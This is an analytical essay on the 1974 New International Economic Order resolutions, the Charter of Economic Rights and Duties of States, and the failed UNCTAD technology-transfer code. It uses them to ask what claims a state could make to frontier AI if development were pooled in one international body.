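# The New International Economic Order, the Right to Development and Claims to Frontier AI

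## Who claimed a right to technology, and four things it can mean

Some people who worry about advanced AI propose that states build the most capable systems only inside one international organisation. A government without such systems may reply that it has a right to develop them, and governments already use this language. Speaking for China at a UN meeting, Ma (2025) said in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* that all countries, whatever their size, strength and wealth, "have the right to AI development". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records that a year later India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models.

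In 1974 developing countries got the UN General Assembly to adopt the New International Economic Order (NIEO), a programme for restructuring world trade, finance and technology. In the years that followed, they argued that richer countries owed them access to technology as a matter of right. That history may give a state grounds to refuse a single AI body, or only grounds to bargain over its terms. Much depends on what the state claims a right to, because a "right to technology" can refer to at least four different demands.

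Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A model at the frontier this year will probably be behind it next year, and a state that matches it then will no longer be building frontier AI. A pooled body is one international organisation that would concentrate frontier development in itself, with its members agreeing not to pursue it elsewhere. That agreement is the contentious part, because a shared laboratory would not restrict anyone's freedom if its members could keep running their own rival projects.

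Much AI lies outside the frontier. In November 2026 a UN scientific panel advised that countries can also use existing systems, adapt openly available models or develop narrower ones for particular tasks, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). A pooled body that worked only on frontier AI would leave most of this alone. But someone has to develop the open models, and a rule that stopped frontier work outside that body might eventually reduce their supply.

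### The developing-country majority

The UN began in 1945 with 51 members. By May 2006 another 140 had joined, the great majority of them former colonies, according to the encyclopedia entry *Membership*. The largest group joined in 1960. The United Nations list of admissions has seventeen new members for that year, all African except Cyprus.

These states were independent but had little influence over the terms on which they traded. In the early 1960s developing countries pressed for a conference on the subject, and the first UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) met in Geneva in 1964. According to UNCTAD, governments found the problems too large for one meeting and turned the conference into a permanent institution with a secretariat and a session every four years. Its first Secretary-General was Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist who had run the UN's economic commission for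 Latin America. The UN General Assembly made UNCTAD one of its own organs on 30 December 1964 by adopting *Establishment of the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development* (1964) without a vote.

UNCTAD was meant to favour less-developed countries, but it had little more than pressure to work with. Taylor and Smith, in *Introduction*, quote a description of it as a forum where richer members would "come under pressure to agree to measures benefiting the less-developed countries". They call it an appendage of the General Assembly, without the autonomous budget of a dedicated agency.

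The Group of 77 (G77), the negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, dates from the same conference. Seventy-seven developing countries signed a joint declaration on 15 June 1964, as the Geneva meeting closed. According to the G77's own history, Prebisch persuaded the reluctant Latin Americans that it was in their interest to join the Africans and Asians in a single group. The G77 now has 134 members but has kept its original name. Its members negotiate jointly on economic questions across the UN system, led by a chair that rotates each year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean.

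The bloc made technology transfer one of its causes. The term means passing know-how, designs, rights and skills to those who lack them, whether by sale, licence, investment or aid. In 1974 UNCTAD's governing board raised its working group on the subject to a full Committee on Transfer of Technology. According to the STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD Committee on Transfer of Technology*, the committee's developing countries wanted to get foreign technology at fairer prices and on fairer conditions, and to correct some of the imbalance in bargaining power between buyer and seller. A firm that wants to license a chemical process, for example, usually knows less about it than the seller does and may have nowhere else to buy it. The committee's work led to the long negotiation over an international code of conduct.

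### What a General Assembly vote can and cannot do

Every state has one vote in the General Assembly. Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, such as the budget or the admission of members, and a simple majority for most others. Two thirds of today's 193 members is 129, so a united G77 can pass almost any resolution.

Most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. Under Article 10 of the Charter, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to members or to the Security Council. Under Article 13, it may start studies and encourage the development of international law. It has stronger powers over the UN's internal affairs, where it approves the budget, divides the expenses among members and creates subsidiary organs. The Assembly can therefore set up a committee on technology and require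 every member to share the cost, but it cannot order a member to hand over technology.

International law binds states mainly through treaties and custom. A treaty is an agreement between states, normally written, that binds only the states that consent to it. This makes treaties clear but easy to avoid, since the states with the most to give are free not to sign.

Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The usual test comes from the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, whose conclusions are annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019). It has two parts, each requiring its own evidence. First, state practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. Second, states must follow the practice out of a sense of legal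 right or obligation (*opinio juris*), not just habit or generosity. If rich states gave vaccines away every year because they thought it decent or useful, that would not create a legal duty to do so.

Soft law consists of declarations, resolutions and codes in which states set norms without binding themselves as they would by treaty. Most General Assembly resolutions are soft law. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law* attributes the lack of binding force partly to drafting, because negotiators reach consensus by using vague terms, which create no obligations. Precise recommendations can carry more weight.

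Soft law can develop into binding law. Under the Commission's conclusions, a resolution can be evidence of a customary rule or help one develop, but it cannot create one by itself. How states vote and explain their votes is also evidence. A treaty rule can become customary law too if states, including those outside the treaty, come to follow it as law.

Large majorities in the General Assembly are not enough to create customary international law. In 1996 the International Court of Justice answered the Assembly's question about whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Year after year the Assembly had called, by large majorities, for a convention banning their use. According to the summary in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court took the votes as a sign of what a very large section of the international community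 desired. It still found no customary ban on nuclear weapons as such, because states remained deeply divided and many held to the doctrine of deterrence.

Under the Commission's conclusions, a state that clearly and persistently objects to a rule while it is forming is not bound by it for as long as it maintains the objection. This is a further obstacle to deriving a duty from votes. The exception matters little for most subjects but a great deal for technology, because a few states hold most of what the others want and a rule that bound everyone except them would be of little use.

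### Four claims

Suppose firms in a few rich countries have developed a new vaccine, and a poorer state claims a right to it. The state could mean any of four things.

A right to technology could mean the freedom to build, so that nobody may stop a state from making the vaccine. If the state's scientists work out the vaccine for themselves and its government pays for a factory, other states must not block the project, but they don't have to help with it, even by sending a manual.

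A right to technology could mean that those who know how to make a vaccine must help a state to make it too. This is the claim to receive, and it requires much more of the other side, which must provide recipes, training and licences at a price the state can pay. At the UN in September 2026, the prime minister of Bangladesh, Tarique Rahman, called for help of this kind with modern technologies. It is hard to say who should bear the duty, because the claimant addresses other governments but private firms hold most of the know-how. A government that accepted the duty would have to compel its firms, pay them or persuade them.

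A state that claims a right to a vaccine could mean that some of the doses belong to it, whoever makes them. Under this claim to a share, the maker owes part of the benefits to states that may have contributed nothing to the work. The benefits can be doses, money or a reserved place in the queue. The recipient learns nothing about making vaccines, which may not matter to it.

Or it could mean that it should have a say when others decide how much testing the vaccine needs and who gets it first. This is the claim to a vote. It holds that those who make decisions owe a seat to those affected by them, though not a veto, so a state can still be outvoted. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made almost exactly this claim about AI. Jahangir and Hendrix report her argument that because the technology will affect every state, it needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

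A state can have one of the four without the others. It may get all the vaccine doses it needs under an agreement that forbids it to make any. It may sit on the board that allocates doses, lose every vote, and receive neither vaccines nor the knowledge to make them. It may also be free to make its own vaccines, but a government with no factory, trained staff or supplier gains very little from a promise that nobody will interfere. In early 2022, 70 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated against COVID-19, compared with 4 percent in low-income countries, according to Li, Uribe and Danish (2022), in *The International Discourse on the Right to Development*.

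A pooled AI body separates the claims in this way. It asks its members to give up the freedom to build at the frontier, and it could offer them a share and a vote in return. A state that objects in the name of its "right to AI" might be refusing that exchange on principle or seeking better terms.

Official statements seldom make clear which of the four they mean. In a single passage, Ma claims three of them for all countries: a right to AI development, a part in decisions and equal enjoyment of the results. Later in the same speech, Ma presents help with capacity as an offer from China rather than an obligation on anyone.

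The freedom to build starts with the strongest legal support, because states generally need no permission for what no rule forbids. In the nuclear weapons case, the Court noted that using a weapon is illegal only when a rule prohibits it, never merely because no rule authorises it. That remark was about using weapons, so it applies to building AI only by analogy. The absence of a prohibition also does not oblige other states not to interfere, and even if they had that duty, a state could still give up its freedom by treaty.

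Restraint and help are hard to separate when the vaccine factory needs a machine that only one country makes, and that country bans its export. The ban could count as stopping the factory or as merely declining to assist it. On a narrow view of the freedom to build, a refusal to sell breaches nothing. China takes a wider view. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs text, asserts "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. If the freedom to build requires a state to keep selling the parts, it includes part of the claim to receive.

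### States, peoples and individuals

All four claims, as set out so far, belong to states, but a right to technology could also belong to others. The first article of the UN's main text on the right to development, the 1986 declaration, gives the right to development to "every human person and all peoples".

In the vaccine example, an individual's right is first a claim against that person's own government, which has to get the doses and distribute them fairly. A people is harder to define. It may live under foreign rule, as a minority within a state, or across several borders, and its right might be a claim against the government that says it represents it. A state's right is a claim against other states, but the government of the day exercises it and can obtain the state's share of doses from abroad, then sell them to its friends.

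American diplomats raised this worry early. In a 1981 paper setting out the United States' approach for the UN working group on the right to development, Peter Berger observed that when delegates said "collectivity", they meant the state in the great majority of cases. He thought this was natural in an organisation of states whose legal framework deals mainly with relations between states. Li and colleagues report that other delegations saw no conflict and held that human rights have both an individual and a collective side.

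The difference matters for AI because only states would negotiate and join a pooled body. A government that gives up its own freedom to build AI may accept a share in return on behalf of its people, who may or may not receive any of it. In 1974 the developing countries made their case chiefly as states, and one of the texts they got passed that year was the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States.

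## The 1974 resolutions and what they said about technology

The Charter was the last of three texts that the developing countries took through the General Assembly in 1974. The Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order and its accompanying Programme of Action on 1 May, and the Charter on 12 December. All three have clauses on technology, although most of the argument at the time was about oil, minerals and nationalised property.

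### Why technology became a grievance

Prebisch, the economist who first ran UNCTAD, had argued since 1950 that trade with industrial countries put exporters of raw materials at a disadvantage, because they sold copper or coffee cheaply and bought machines at high prices. Later writers, among them Samir Amin in Egypt and Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto in Latin America, developed a broader account, dependency theory. It holds that poor countries are poor partly because they supply rich economies that need them to remain suppliers, and not just because they started developing later. Forji Amin (2026), in *Revisiting the Charter on Economic Rights and Duties of States*, traces the whole 1974 programme to this line of thought.

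One remedy was to manufacture at home what a country used to import. Many Latin American governments tried this, but then had to import the know-how instead. Constantine Vaitsos, who had advised Colombia's planning department, analysed the economics of this problem in *Comercialización de Tecnologia en el Pacto Andino* (1973). He pointed out that foreign manufacturers in several Latin American countries got less than a fifth of their funds there from direct foreign investment and the rest from local savings and loans, so they mattered more for their knowledge than for their capital.

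Vaitsos objected even to the term "technology transfer", because technology is bought and sold, and nobody speaks of the "transfer" of copper, cotton or television sets. It usually costs a seller who already has a process some tens of thousands of dollars to supply it to one more customer. The customer might have to spend millions to develop a substitute, or might be unable to develop one at all. Any price in that range can suit both sides, so the price depends on bargaining power, and the buyer usually has less. Judging what know-how is worth takes much of the same knowledge that is for sale. The know-how also tends to come bundled with machines and ingredients from the same seller, who can charge more for them to make up for a lower royalty.

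Vaitsos's best-known figures measure that hidden part of the price. In Colombia's pharmaceutical industry, foreign-owned subsidiaries overpaid for imported ingredients by 155 percent on average, while Colombian-owned firms overpaid by 19 percent. A subsidiary that overpays its own parent company is moving profit out of the country. The foreign drug firms declared an average profit rate of 6.1 percent to the Colombian authorities, but Vaitsos put it at 79.1 percent after adjusting for the overpricing, royalties and consultancy fees. Drugs may have been an extreme case, since the cost of an ingredient does not include the research behind it, but that does not easily explain why foreign subsidiaries overpaid so much more than local firms.

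UNCTAD commissioned studies of the problems developing countries faced when buying advanced technology. Sanjaya Lall's *Technological Dependence and the International Pharmaceutical Industry* examined how the structure of the world drug industry affected them. Developing countries complained about high prices and restrictive licences, which might oblige the buyer to get its ingredients from the seller, forbid it to export the product, or require it to give the seller any improvements it made.

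Five Andean countries (Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru) acted on such complaints at the end of 1970 by adopting Decision 24, a common set of rules on foreign capital, licences, patents and trademarks for the Andean Pact, their regional trade bloc. A national authority had to approve every contract for imported technology and was to reject any that tied the buyer to the seller's ingredients. A subsidiary could no longer pay royalties to its parent company. The Andean governments did not need foreign consent because they were regulating business within their own borders, but they risked sellers going elsewhere.

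Getting the sellers' own governments to cooperate was harder. According to the STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD-III, Santiago*, the G77 was divided when it came to UNCTAD's third session, held in Santiago, Chile, in 1972. Some members wanted more trade and aid, while others blamed imperialism for the gap between rich and poor. The industrialised countries preferred to discuss what incentives developing countries should offer foreign investors. Britain dismissed a proposed technology bank as nonsense, and the United States refused to give its companies incentives to speed up transfers. In the resulting resolution, governments encouraged developing countries to register technology contracts and help their own firms negotiate, and asked developed countries to help identify restrictive practices.

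Mexico's president, Luis Echeverría, made a more ambitious proposal at Santiago. He wanted a charter that would put the world economy on a "firm legal footing", with technology transfer among its principles (Brower and Tepe, 1975, *The Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States*). The conference voted 90 to none, with 19 abstentions, to set up a working group to draft one. The United States abstained but joined the group.

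### The oil price and the special session

Between October 1973 and January 1974 the oil-exporting countries roughly quadrupled the price of crude. For the first time a group of developing countries had something the industrial world could not do without, and producers of copper or bauxite hoped to copy them. Houari Boumediène, the president of Algeria, an oil exporter, took the opportunity to call for a special session of the General Assembly on raw materials and development, which opened on 9 April 1974. The French delegate noted that in 29 years the Assembly had never before held a special session on economic relations.

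The leverage had limits. Higher oil prices hurt poor importers most, and delegates spent much of the session on emergency relief for them. The leverage also applied to raw materials and not to technology, which developing countries were still buying. The wording of the resolutions reflects that difference.

### Rights, duties and "should"

*United Nations General Assembly Resolution 3201 (S-VI)* (1974) contains both texts of 1 May. *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 3281 (XXIX)* (1974) is the Charter. The table groups their main clauses on technology, and the clauses most closely related to it, under the four claims.

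| Clause | Subject | Key words | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, 4(c) | Solving world economic problems | "full and effective participation" | Vote |
| Declaration, 4(e) | Control of resources and economic activities | "inalienable right" | Freedom to build |
| Declaration, 4(p) | Access to science and technology | "giving", without a giver | Receive |
| Programme, section IV | Code of conduct, better terms, research aid | "all efforts should be made" | Receive |
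| Charter, article 7 | Choosing the means and goals of development | "has the right"; all states "have the duty" to help remove obstacles | Freedom to build |
| Charter, article 10 | International economic decisions and their benefits | "have the right" | Vote and share |
| Charter, article 13(1) | Benefits of science and technology | "has the right" | Share |
| Charter, article 13(2)–(4) | Transfer, infrastructure, research, guidelines | "should" | Receive |
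| Charter, article 15 | Disarmament and the money it frees | "have the duty" | Share of the savings |

Paragraph 4 of the Declaration lists twenty principles on which the new order "should be founded". Principle 4(p) concerns giving developing countries access to modern science and technology, promoting technology transfer, and creating "indigenous technology" suited to their economies. This is a claim to receive technology, but it does not use the word "right" or specify who must provide the technology.

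Principle 4(e) is much stronger. It gives every state full permanent sovereignty over its natural resources "and all economic activities", and forbids coercing a state to stop it from exercising this right. Running a laboratory or a data centre is an economic activity, so a government could cite 4(e) today to defend its freedom to build one. But the drafters were thinking mainly of mines and oil wells, and the right they spelled out was nationalisation.

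Principle 4(c) is a claim to a vote, and paragraph 2 contains a broader claim, that developing countries should take an equal part in all decisions that concern the international community. Paragraph 1 contains the complaint that the benefits of technological progress "are not shared equitably", but no principle in the list is a claim to a share of technology.

Section IV of the Programme of Action is the practical counterpart of 4(p), and its five items are:

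- (a) an international code of conduct for technology transfer, which UNCTAD went on to negotiate;
- (b) access to modern technology "on improved terms", with adaptation to local conditions;
- (c) a significant expansion of help from developed countries with research and with creating indigenous technology;
- (d) changes to commercial practice to suit developing countries, and an end to abuse of sellers' rights;
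- (e) cooperation in research on natural resources and energy.

Items (a) and (d) would change the rules of the market that Vaitsos had described. Item (b) is about the terms on which buyers get access, and only (c) is plainly a request for aid. None of the five is a demand for technology free of charge. The phrase "all efforts should be made" governs the whole list, and again no particular party is obliged to make those efforts.

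The Charter specifies more carefully who owes what. Under article 7, each state has the right to choose its means and goals of development and to use its resources fully, and all states have the duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to that use. This is the broad form of the freedom to build. Article 7 could apply to a ban on chip exports if the ban counts as an obstacle to using a country's resources, though the article concerns a country's own resources and does not mention technology.

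Article 10 gives states the right to take part "fully and effectively" in international decisions on economic, financial and monetary problems, and to share fairly in the benefits of those decisions. States exercise this right through the appropriate organisations "in accordance with their existing and evolving rules". At the International Monetary Fund, those rules gave rich countries most of the votes, so a poor country could have the right to take part and still have very little voting power.

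Article 13 is the Charter's main provision on technology. Its first paragraph gives every state "the right to benefit" from advances in science and technology, the broadest claim to a share in the three texts. Under the second paragraph, all states "should" promote technology transfer and facilitate developing countries' access to technology. Under the third, developed countries "should" help developing countries build up their research and infrastructure, and under the fourth, all states "should" cooperate in research towards guidelines or regulations for transfer.

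The second paragraph also protects technology's holders and suppliers. Under it, states should promote transfer "with proper regard for all legitimate interests", including the rights and duties of "holders, suppliers and recipients of technology". A company that refuses to license a process below its asking price could rely on this article as readily as the government that wants the process. The article does not rank the two interests, beyond the general aim of helping developing countries.

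The right in article 13 is firm, but the matching duty is only a "should". Article 5 uses stronger wording for associations of raw material producers, such as the oil exporters. All states have the right to form them, and all others "have the duty to respect that right" by not taking measures against them. The developing countries obtained stronger wording for the raw materials they held than for the technology they needed. They also used the weaker wording for a debt of their own, since article 2 says that a state that nationalises foreign property "should" pay appropriate compensation. Brower and Tepe complained that this expressed a wish and not an obligation. On the same reading, article 13 does not oblige any state to transfer technology.

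Article 15 fits the four claims least well. It gives all states a duty to promote complete disarmament "under effective international control" and to put a substantial part of the savings into developing countries. This is a claim to a share of money, but it also means that the Charter's sponsors did not think states must remain free to build every technology. They were willing to see states give up weapons, provided that all states did so and developing countries gained from it. Brower and Tepe considered disarmament a side issue that did not belong in the Charter. A motion to delete the article failed by 76 votes to 22, with 24 abstentions.

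### Who agreed to what

The General Assembly adopted the Declaration and the Programme of Action without a vote on the evening of 1 May. The UN General Assembly's *2229th Plenary Meeting* (1974) records that the president asked whether anyone objected, and nobody did. Delegates then explained what they did not accept. The American delegate, John Scali, denied that there had been a consensus. He said the United States had kept quiet only because a last-second objection would have deepened the divisions, and he warned that "the steamroller is not the vehicle for solving vital, complex problems".

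The American objections were mostly about property and markets. The United States objected to the Declaration's right to nationalise because it came without a duty to pay compensation under international law. It also rejected producers' associations as a means of development and any fixed link between the prices of developing countries' exports and imports. West Germany, France, Canada and Australia had similar reservations about nationalisation. Canada would have abstained on the Programme of Action if there had been a separate vote on it. Sweden and Finland welcomed both texts, and China thought them too mild in places.

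Speakers said little about technology that evening. France would have preferred "directives" to a "code of conduct" because it thought the latter term prejudged work in other UN bodies. Belgium, also speaking for Luxembourg, wanted section IV carried out in step with the work at UNCTAD. No speaker objected to 4(p), but this does not amount to general agreement, since Scali had said that the Programme of Action had too many objectionable features to list.

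The Charter did go to a vote, with 120 states in favour, 6 against and 10 abstaining. Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. Austria, Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain abstained. Together, these sixteen states held much of the technology that the others wanted.

According to Brower and Tepe, the sponsors wanted the Charter to be binding law but failed to secure this in the negotiations. Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican diplomat who chaired the working group, had told it to formulate "legal, and therefore obligatory, rights and duties". The American representative doubted that states would give up that much sovereignty. In the final committee stage, Mexico, on behalf of the sponsors, removed the words that would have made the Charter a codification of law. The purpose "to codify and develop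 rules for" the new order became "to promote" it.

The main industrial countries still would not vote for the Charter, chiefly because article 2 left compensation for nationalised property to the law and courts of the nationalising state. Fourteen industrial countries proposed a substitute with "just compensation" and a duty to honour international obligations, but it lost heavily. Nine of them had also asked for more time to negotiate, and that request lost by 81 votes to 20, with 15 abstentions.

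Article 13, by contrast, passed in committee with no votes against it. Brower and Tepe took this as a sign that the developed countries were ready to compromise. Those countries may also have had little to lose by accepting an article with so many "shoulds" and with suppliers' rights written into it. Brower and Tepe had a side in the dispute, since they wrote for a committee of the American Bar Association and Brower had been acting legal adviser at the State Department. But they put the developing countries' difficulty plainly: any development programme depended on technology from the developed countries, which were getting too little in return to bind themselves.

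Nine months later, the General Assembly addressed what a government can do about technology it does not own, a question the 1974 texts had left open. In the UN General Assembly's *Development and international economic co-operation* (1975), states acknowledged that private institutions develop most advanced industrial technology in market economies. Developed countries should "facilitate and encourage" those institutions to provide it. They should also give "the freest and fullest possible access" to technology whose transfer was not up to private owners. The strongest wording on access therefore applied only to technology that governments controlled, which was little of the technology used in most industrial processes.

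### Texaco v. Libya and the value of a majority

Libya soon used the 1974 texts in a dispute with two American oil companies, Texaco Overseas Petroleum and California Asiatic. It had granted them fourteen concessions between 1955 and 1968. It nationalised 51 percent of their rights and property in 1973 and the rest in 1974. The companies invoked the arbitration clause in their contracts. Libya refused to take part, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed a sole arbitrator, the French law professor René-Jean Dupuy, who issued his award on 19 January 1977.

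In TransLex's *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977), Dupuy accepted that the right to nationalise was "unquestionable" and part of customary law. But Libya had promised not to change the companies' contractual rights without their consent. Dupuy reasoned that Libya had exercised its sovereignty in making that promise, so it could not invoke sovereignty to break it. He ordered Libya to perform the contracts. The two sides eventually settled for $152 million worth of crude oil.

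Dupuy also had to decide whether the UN resolutions had changed the law in Libya's favour. The published headnote to *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company and California Asiatic Oil Company v the Government* lists two considerations for judging whether a resolution reflects customary law: its nature and the character of the voting.

Dupuy considered which states had voted for a resolution as well as how many. In 1962 the General Assembly adopted resolution 1803 on permanent sovereignty by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. It required a state that nationalised property to pay compensation in accordance with both its own law and international law. Developing countries and major Western exporters of capital, including the United States, voted for it. The Charter passed by a larger majority, but most of the large market economies voted against it or abstained. Dupuy also considered whether a text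 recorded a rule that states already generally accepted or proposed a new one. He concluded that resolution 1803 reflected customary law on nationalisation and that article 2 of the Charter did not.

The award contains no ruling on article 13, but the same test can be applied to it. Article 13 has a stronger voting record than article 2, since no state opposed it in committee. However, the states that held the technology declined to vote for the Charter as a whole, and they could accept an article full of "shoulds" without thinking that it bound them. The nature of the text makes article 13 a weaker case than article 2, because in 1974 there was no general practice of handing over technology as a legal duty for it to record. Even if article 13 did become custom, it would only require states to promote and facilitate transfer with proper regard for suppliers, which a government could do with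 a modest aid programme.

Dupuy's award is weaker authority than its frequent citation suggests. Khalifa (1983), in *Texaco Petroleum v. The Government of Libya*, argued that a case becomes one-sided when one party is absent, however hard the arbitrator tries to anticipate the missing arguments. Lawyers also disagreed about the rights of private companies under international law, and a sole arbitrator was likely to reflect one school of thought, whereas a panel of three might have had to find common ground. Still, Dupuy's way of reading resolutions is close to the International Law Commission's later conclusions on customary international law.

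### The case for the Charter

Defenders of the Charter reply that this test favours the states that made the old rules. If a new rule needs the consent of the states it would burden, the law will change only when those states want it to. Castañeda had argued at the start of the drafting that merely codifying existing economic law would amount to defending a status quo that had not promoted the welfare of "two-thirds of mankind". Mohammed Bedjaoui, an Algerian jurist who later became president of the International Court of Justice, developed the argument in a 1979 book on the new order. Forji Amin reports that Bedjaoui saw the Charter as expressing the hope for an international order that would be just to all its members and would recognise both the injustices of colonialism and the inequities of economic dependence.

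This is a strong objection to the fairness of the existing rules but a weaker one to Dupuy's conclusion about what those rules were. Most of the states that had no say when the old law took shape had one in 1974, and they used it to adopt a text from which their own sponsors had removed the binding language. Forji Amin, who defends the Charter, accepts that it created no enforceable obligations and cites the legal scholar Nico Schrijver, who found that it reflected a collective political consensus among developing countries but not the universal acceptance that customary law would have needed.

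Forji Amin argues that the Charter is still useful as a guide to what international economic law should become. Forji Amin writes in the tradition of Third World Approaches to International Law, a school that studies how the law has served colonial and post-colonial power, and reads the Charter's principles of sovereignty, equality and solidarity as forerunners of present demands for "technology justice", debt relief and climate reparations. Much of the evidence concerns minerals. Indonesia restricted exports of nickel ore to have more of it processed at home, which is close to the spirit of article 2. In 2022 a World Trade Organization panel found the measures inconsistent with trade rules Indonesia had accepted by treaty.

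## The UNCTAD code on technology transfer and why it failed

The Programme of Action had called for an international code of conduct on technology transfer, and developing countries spent more than a decade at UNCTAD trying to get one. It was their most serious attempt to turn a general claim to technology into rules for contracts. When the talks broke down in June 1985, the delegates had agreed on most of the text. They still disagreed mainly on the provisions that would have required companies or governments to change their behavior.

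### From the Pugwash draft to the conference

States negotiated in blocs at UNCTAD. The G77 faced Group B (the Western industrial countries and Japan) and Group D (the socialist states of Eastern Europe). China made its own proposals.

The talks stalled early. In an interview quoted by the STEPS Centre, the science policy scholar Geoffrey Oldham recalled that the G77 wanted a mandatory code while Group B wanted a voluntary one, "if it was going to exist at all". Pugwash, a movement of scientists better known for its work on nuclear disarmament, wrote its own draft to break the deadlock, but Group B rejected it. In 1975 the blocs submitted rival proposals. Government experts tried to merge them until 1978, when a formal UN conference took over. It met six times before the talks broke down.

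Negotiators reached most of their agreement early. UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1980), which records the text as it stood on 6 May of that year, already has nearly complete chapters on definitions, principles, national regulation, special treatment for developing countries and international collaboration. The main gain of the next five years was a chapter on the duties of buyers and sellers. The disputed wording in the chapter on restrictive practices changed little between 1980 and 1985.

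Skelton (1981), in *UNCTAD'S Draft Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology*, saw the G77 as devising new legal standards and Groups B and D as protecting existing ones. On the actual wording, though, Group D sided with the G77 in wanting "shall" instead of "should" and a longer list of practices to avoid. It agreed with Group B on arbitration and on letting sellers restrict exports in some cases.

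### The text of June 1985

UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1985) sets out the code as it stood when the sixth session closed on 5 June. The disputed words are in square brackets, and asterisks show which bloc wanted them.

| Part | What all blocs accepted | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | All peoples' right to benefit from science and technology | Whether the code binds; whether states "ensure" or "encourage" compliance by their firms |
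| 1. Definitions and scope | What counts as a transfer | Whether a deal inside one country counts as international when one party is foreign-owned |
| 2. Objectives and principles | Fair and reasonable terms; respect for sovereignty and for industrial property | "Shall" or "should" |
| 3. National regulation | States' right to screen, register and approve contracts | Nothing |
| 4. Restrictive practices | Most of the wording for fourteen practices | The title, the opening test, subsidiaries, export restrictions, six further practices |
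| 5. Duties of the parties | Honest negotiation, disclosure of known risks, guarantees | Confidentiality; a clause on disputes |
| 6. Special treatment for developing countries | What developed countries' governments should do | Nothing |
| 7. International collaboration | Exchange of information, joint programmes | The word "business" |
| 8. Institutions | The tasks of an oversight body that may not judge individual states or firms | Which committee; the terms of a later review |
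| 9. Applicable law and disputes | Nothing | The whole chapter |

The agreed chapters contained substantive provisions. Chapter 3 would have given international approval to the kind of contract screening the Andean countries introduced with Decision 24. Under chapter 5, sellers should disclose known health, safety and environmental risks and take into account buyers' requests for spare parts and training of local staff. Chapter 6 repeats the General Assembly's 1975 wording on access to technology that private owners do not control. For privately controlled technology, it provides only that governments of developed countries should "facilitate access" as far as practicable.

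Stanislaw Soltysinski, a Polish jurist and one of six experts whom UNCTAD consulted in 1987, thought the blocs' existing laws explained why they agreed on some chapters and not on others. He pointed out that countries seldom had mandatory laws on the subjects of the agreed chapters, such as principles, collaboration and special treatment, but many had them on restrictive practices and on the choice of law and courts. It appeared to him that each bloc had tacitly assumed that it would not have to change its own laws. UNCTAD's *Draft International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1988) contains the experts' joint report and individual papers.

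### Binding force, law and courts

The G77 wanted the preamble to declare that only a legally binding instrument could regulate technology transfer effectively. Group B offered "guidelines". By early 1981 the developing countries had conceded a lot. According to *International Technology Transfer* (Blair 1981), they were proposing a code that would be voluntary for the first six years, followed by a meeting to decide its legal nature. In 1985 the president of the conference, M. Pravda of Czechoslovakia, proposed "universally acceptable recommendations", with a review after five years. In May 1985 the G77's own paper on restrictive practices used the non-binding "should".

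This concession did not reassure everyone. Homer Blair, an American speaking for a licensing audience, expected governments to base legislation on even a voluntary code. He also expected "creative attorneys" who wanted to escape a licence or overturn a patent to persuade judges that the code had moral, if not legal, force. Soltysinski complained that nobody had settled what a government would have to do at home after accepting a voluntary code. The blocs therefore could not tell how much they were conceding.

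The blocs also disagreed about whose law should govern a licence. At the first session of the conference, in 1978, the G77 proposed that the law of the buyer's country should govern matters of public policy and sovereignty, and that its courts should hear disputes about them. Group B wanted the parties to choose the law and the court, provided they had a reasonable basis for the choice. Blair reports that developed countries did not expect courts in developing countries to interpret an agreement on its merits, while the G77 expected a developed country's law to be biased. He recommended using the law of a developed country that had no part in the deal.

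By 1985 every draft let the parties choose the law governing their contract, and the dispute had narrowed to the limits on that choice. Pravda's text preserved any national rules that a contract cannot override. The G77 wanted to allow a choice only where the buyer's national law permitted it. Luiz Olavo Baptista, a Brazilian lawyer among the six experts, thought the Western position inconsistent. Western governments insisted on being able to block transfers on national security grounds, which he considered a form of public policy, yet they resisted when developing countries invoked public policy to promote development.

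### Competition or development

Chapter 4 lists practices that buyers and sellers should avoid. Because almost every licence restricts the buyer in some way, the chapter needed an opening passage, which the negotiators called the chapeau, to explain when a listed practice is objectionable.

Group B wanted a competition test. According to the 1987 experts, the legal thinking behind it was that licensing is useful and always somewhat restrictive. On this view, a restriction is wrong only if it goes further than the seller needs to protect and exploit its rights and also significantly reduces competition in the market concerned. In 1985 Group B proposed taking the standard from the UN rules on restrictive business practices, which the General Assembly had adopted in 1980.

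The G77 wanted a development test, under which a practice was to be avoided if it had "a restrictive or an adverse effect" on the transfer of technology. Anyone judging a practice would consider, among other things, its effects on the economic and technological development of the buyer's country. Officials who screened licences in developing countries were trying to even out bargaining strength, build up local industry and increase exports, and many of their countries had no competition law.

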